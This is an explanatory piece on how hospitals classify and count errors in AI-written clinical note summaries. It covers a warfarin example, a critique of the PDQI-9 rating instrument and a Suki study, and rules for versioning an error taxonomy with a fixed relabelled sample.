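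Suppose Mrs A used to take warfarin, an older drug that prevents blood clots, and stopped when she started apixaban. An early AI system might receive only the notes from her latest admission, which don't mention warfarin. A newer one searches her whole record, finds an old clinic letter that does, and wrongly writes that she takes both drugs. Taking them together could cause serious bleeding.

The mistake fits none of the existing categories well. "Unsupported addition" covers only statements that are not in the record, but this statement is in the record. "Wrong medication detail" covers the dose, frequency or route of a drug the patient does take. If the mistake were labelled "Fabricated content", the developer would look for invented text, but the system's fault was ignoring the letter's date.

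A current dispute over the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which dates from 2012, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an instrument's age is the problem. Reviewers use PDQI-9 to rate clinical notes on nine criteria, including whether they are accurate, thorough, organised and concise. PDSQI-9 is a later adaptation for AI-written summaries. Hospitals now use the original to assess AI scribes, although its developers validated it on a small sample of inpatient notes.

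Researchers at Suki argue that the industry's tool for scoring the quality of clinical notes is unsuitable for notes written by AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*. In their study of 84 paired notes from four specialties, reviewers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination, their assessments of accuracy were unreliable, and scores varied with the AI model that wrote the note. The researchers want reviewers to check each sentence for specific errors and developers to publish how well reviewers agree.

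Suki sells an AI scribe and is exploring a new rubric, so it has an interest in which faults the industry counts. The article quotes nobody outside the company.

The paper's findings also support its case less well than they seem to. Scores should vary between models if some models write better notes. Disagreement about hallucinations is a problem for any method, and marking hallucinations sentence by sentence will not help until reviewers have a definition they all apply the same way. The main complaint, that an overall rating can hide an invented dose, would have been just as true of a doctor's note in 2012. It is an objection to using quality criteria to find errors, so new criteria would have the same weakness. Publishing how well reviewers agree is still a good idea.

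### Revising without losing comparability

Frequent changes to a taxonomy make it impossible to compare this year's counts with last year's. If the taxonomy never changes, reviewers will force new errors into old categories. A few rules can limit both problems.

Suppose 3% of errors in the pilot were classified as "other". The steering group could check each new batch of 200 errors and review the taxonomy if 12 or more are in that category. If the true rate is still 3%, about 2% of batches will trigger a review by chance. If the rate has risen to 8%, any given batch has about an 88% chance of triggering one. A single critical error under "other" should also trigger a review immediately.

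The share of errors filed under "other" can rise even when no new kind of error has appeared. If a better model halves the number of ordinary errors and the number of unusual ones stays the same, the share will rise from 3% to nearly 6%. A low share can also mislead, because a busy reviewer may file the warfarin mistake under "wrong medication detail". A few reviewers should therefore read a sample without the list whenever the hospital changes its AI system.

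Clarifying an example or correcting a typo would change a taxonomy from version 1.0 to 1.1. Adding or splitting a category, or changing what it covers, would make the taxonomy version 2.0 and require a panel vote. The panel needs to see only the categories that change and their neighbours. Every published count should include the version number, and old codebooks should stay available.

**A fixed sample.** The steering group keeps 100 labelled summaries and has reviewers label them again whenever a major version comes out. They should use both the old and the new version, because reviewers change as well as definitions. Invented results might look like this:

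| Reviewers | Version | Errors in 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 240 |
| Current | 1.0 | 250 |
| Current | 2.0 | 276 |

The total has risen by 36 errors, or 15%, with 10 due to the change of reviewers and 26 to the new definitions. Suppose a hospital's system made 2.4 errors per summary last year and 2.6 this year. Dividing 2.6 by 1.15 gives about 2.3 errors under the old reviewers and definitions, so the system has probably improved slightly. Each reviewer should use both versions across the sample, but different reviewers should apply them to any given summary so that memory doesn't affect the result.

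The 15% adjustment is safe only if the new summaries contain roughly the same mix of errors as the fixed sample. If most of the 26 extra errors are drugs copied from old letters, a system that never searches old letters needs almost no adjustment. The steering group should therefore publish the comparison for each category as well as the total, and add a batch of summaries to the sample for each new generation of models. It should also keep the old batches so that it can compare results with earlier years.
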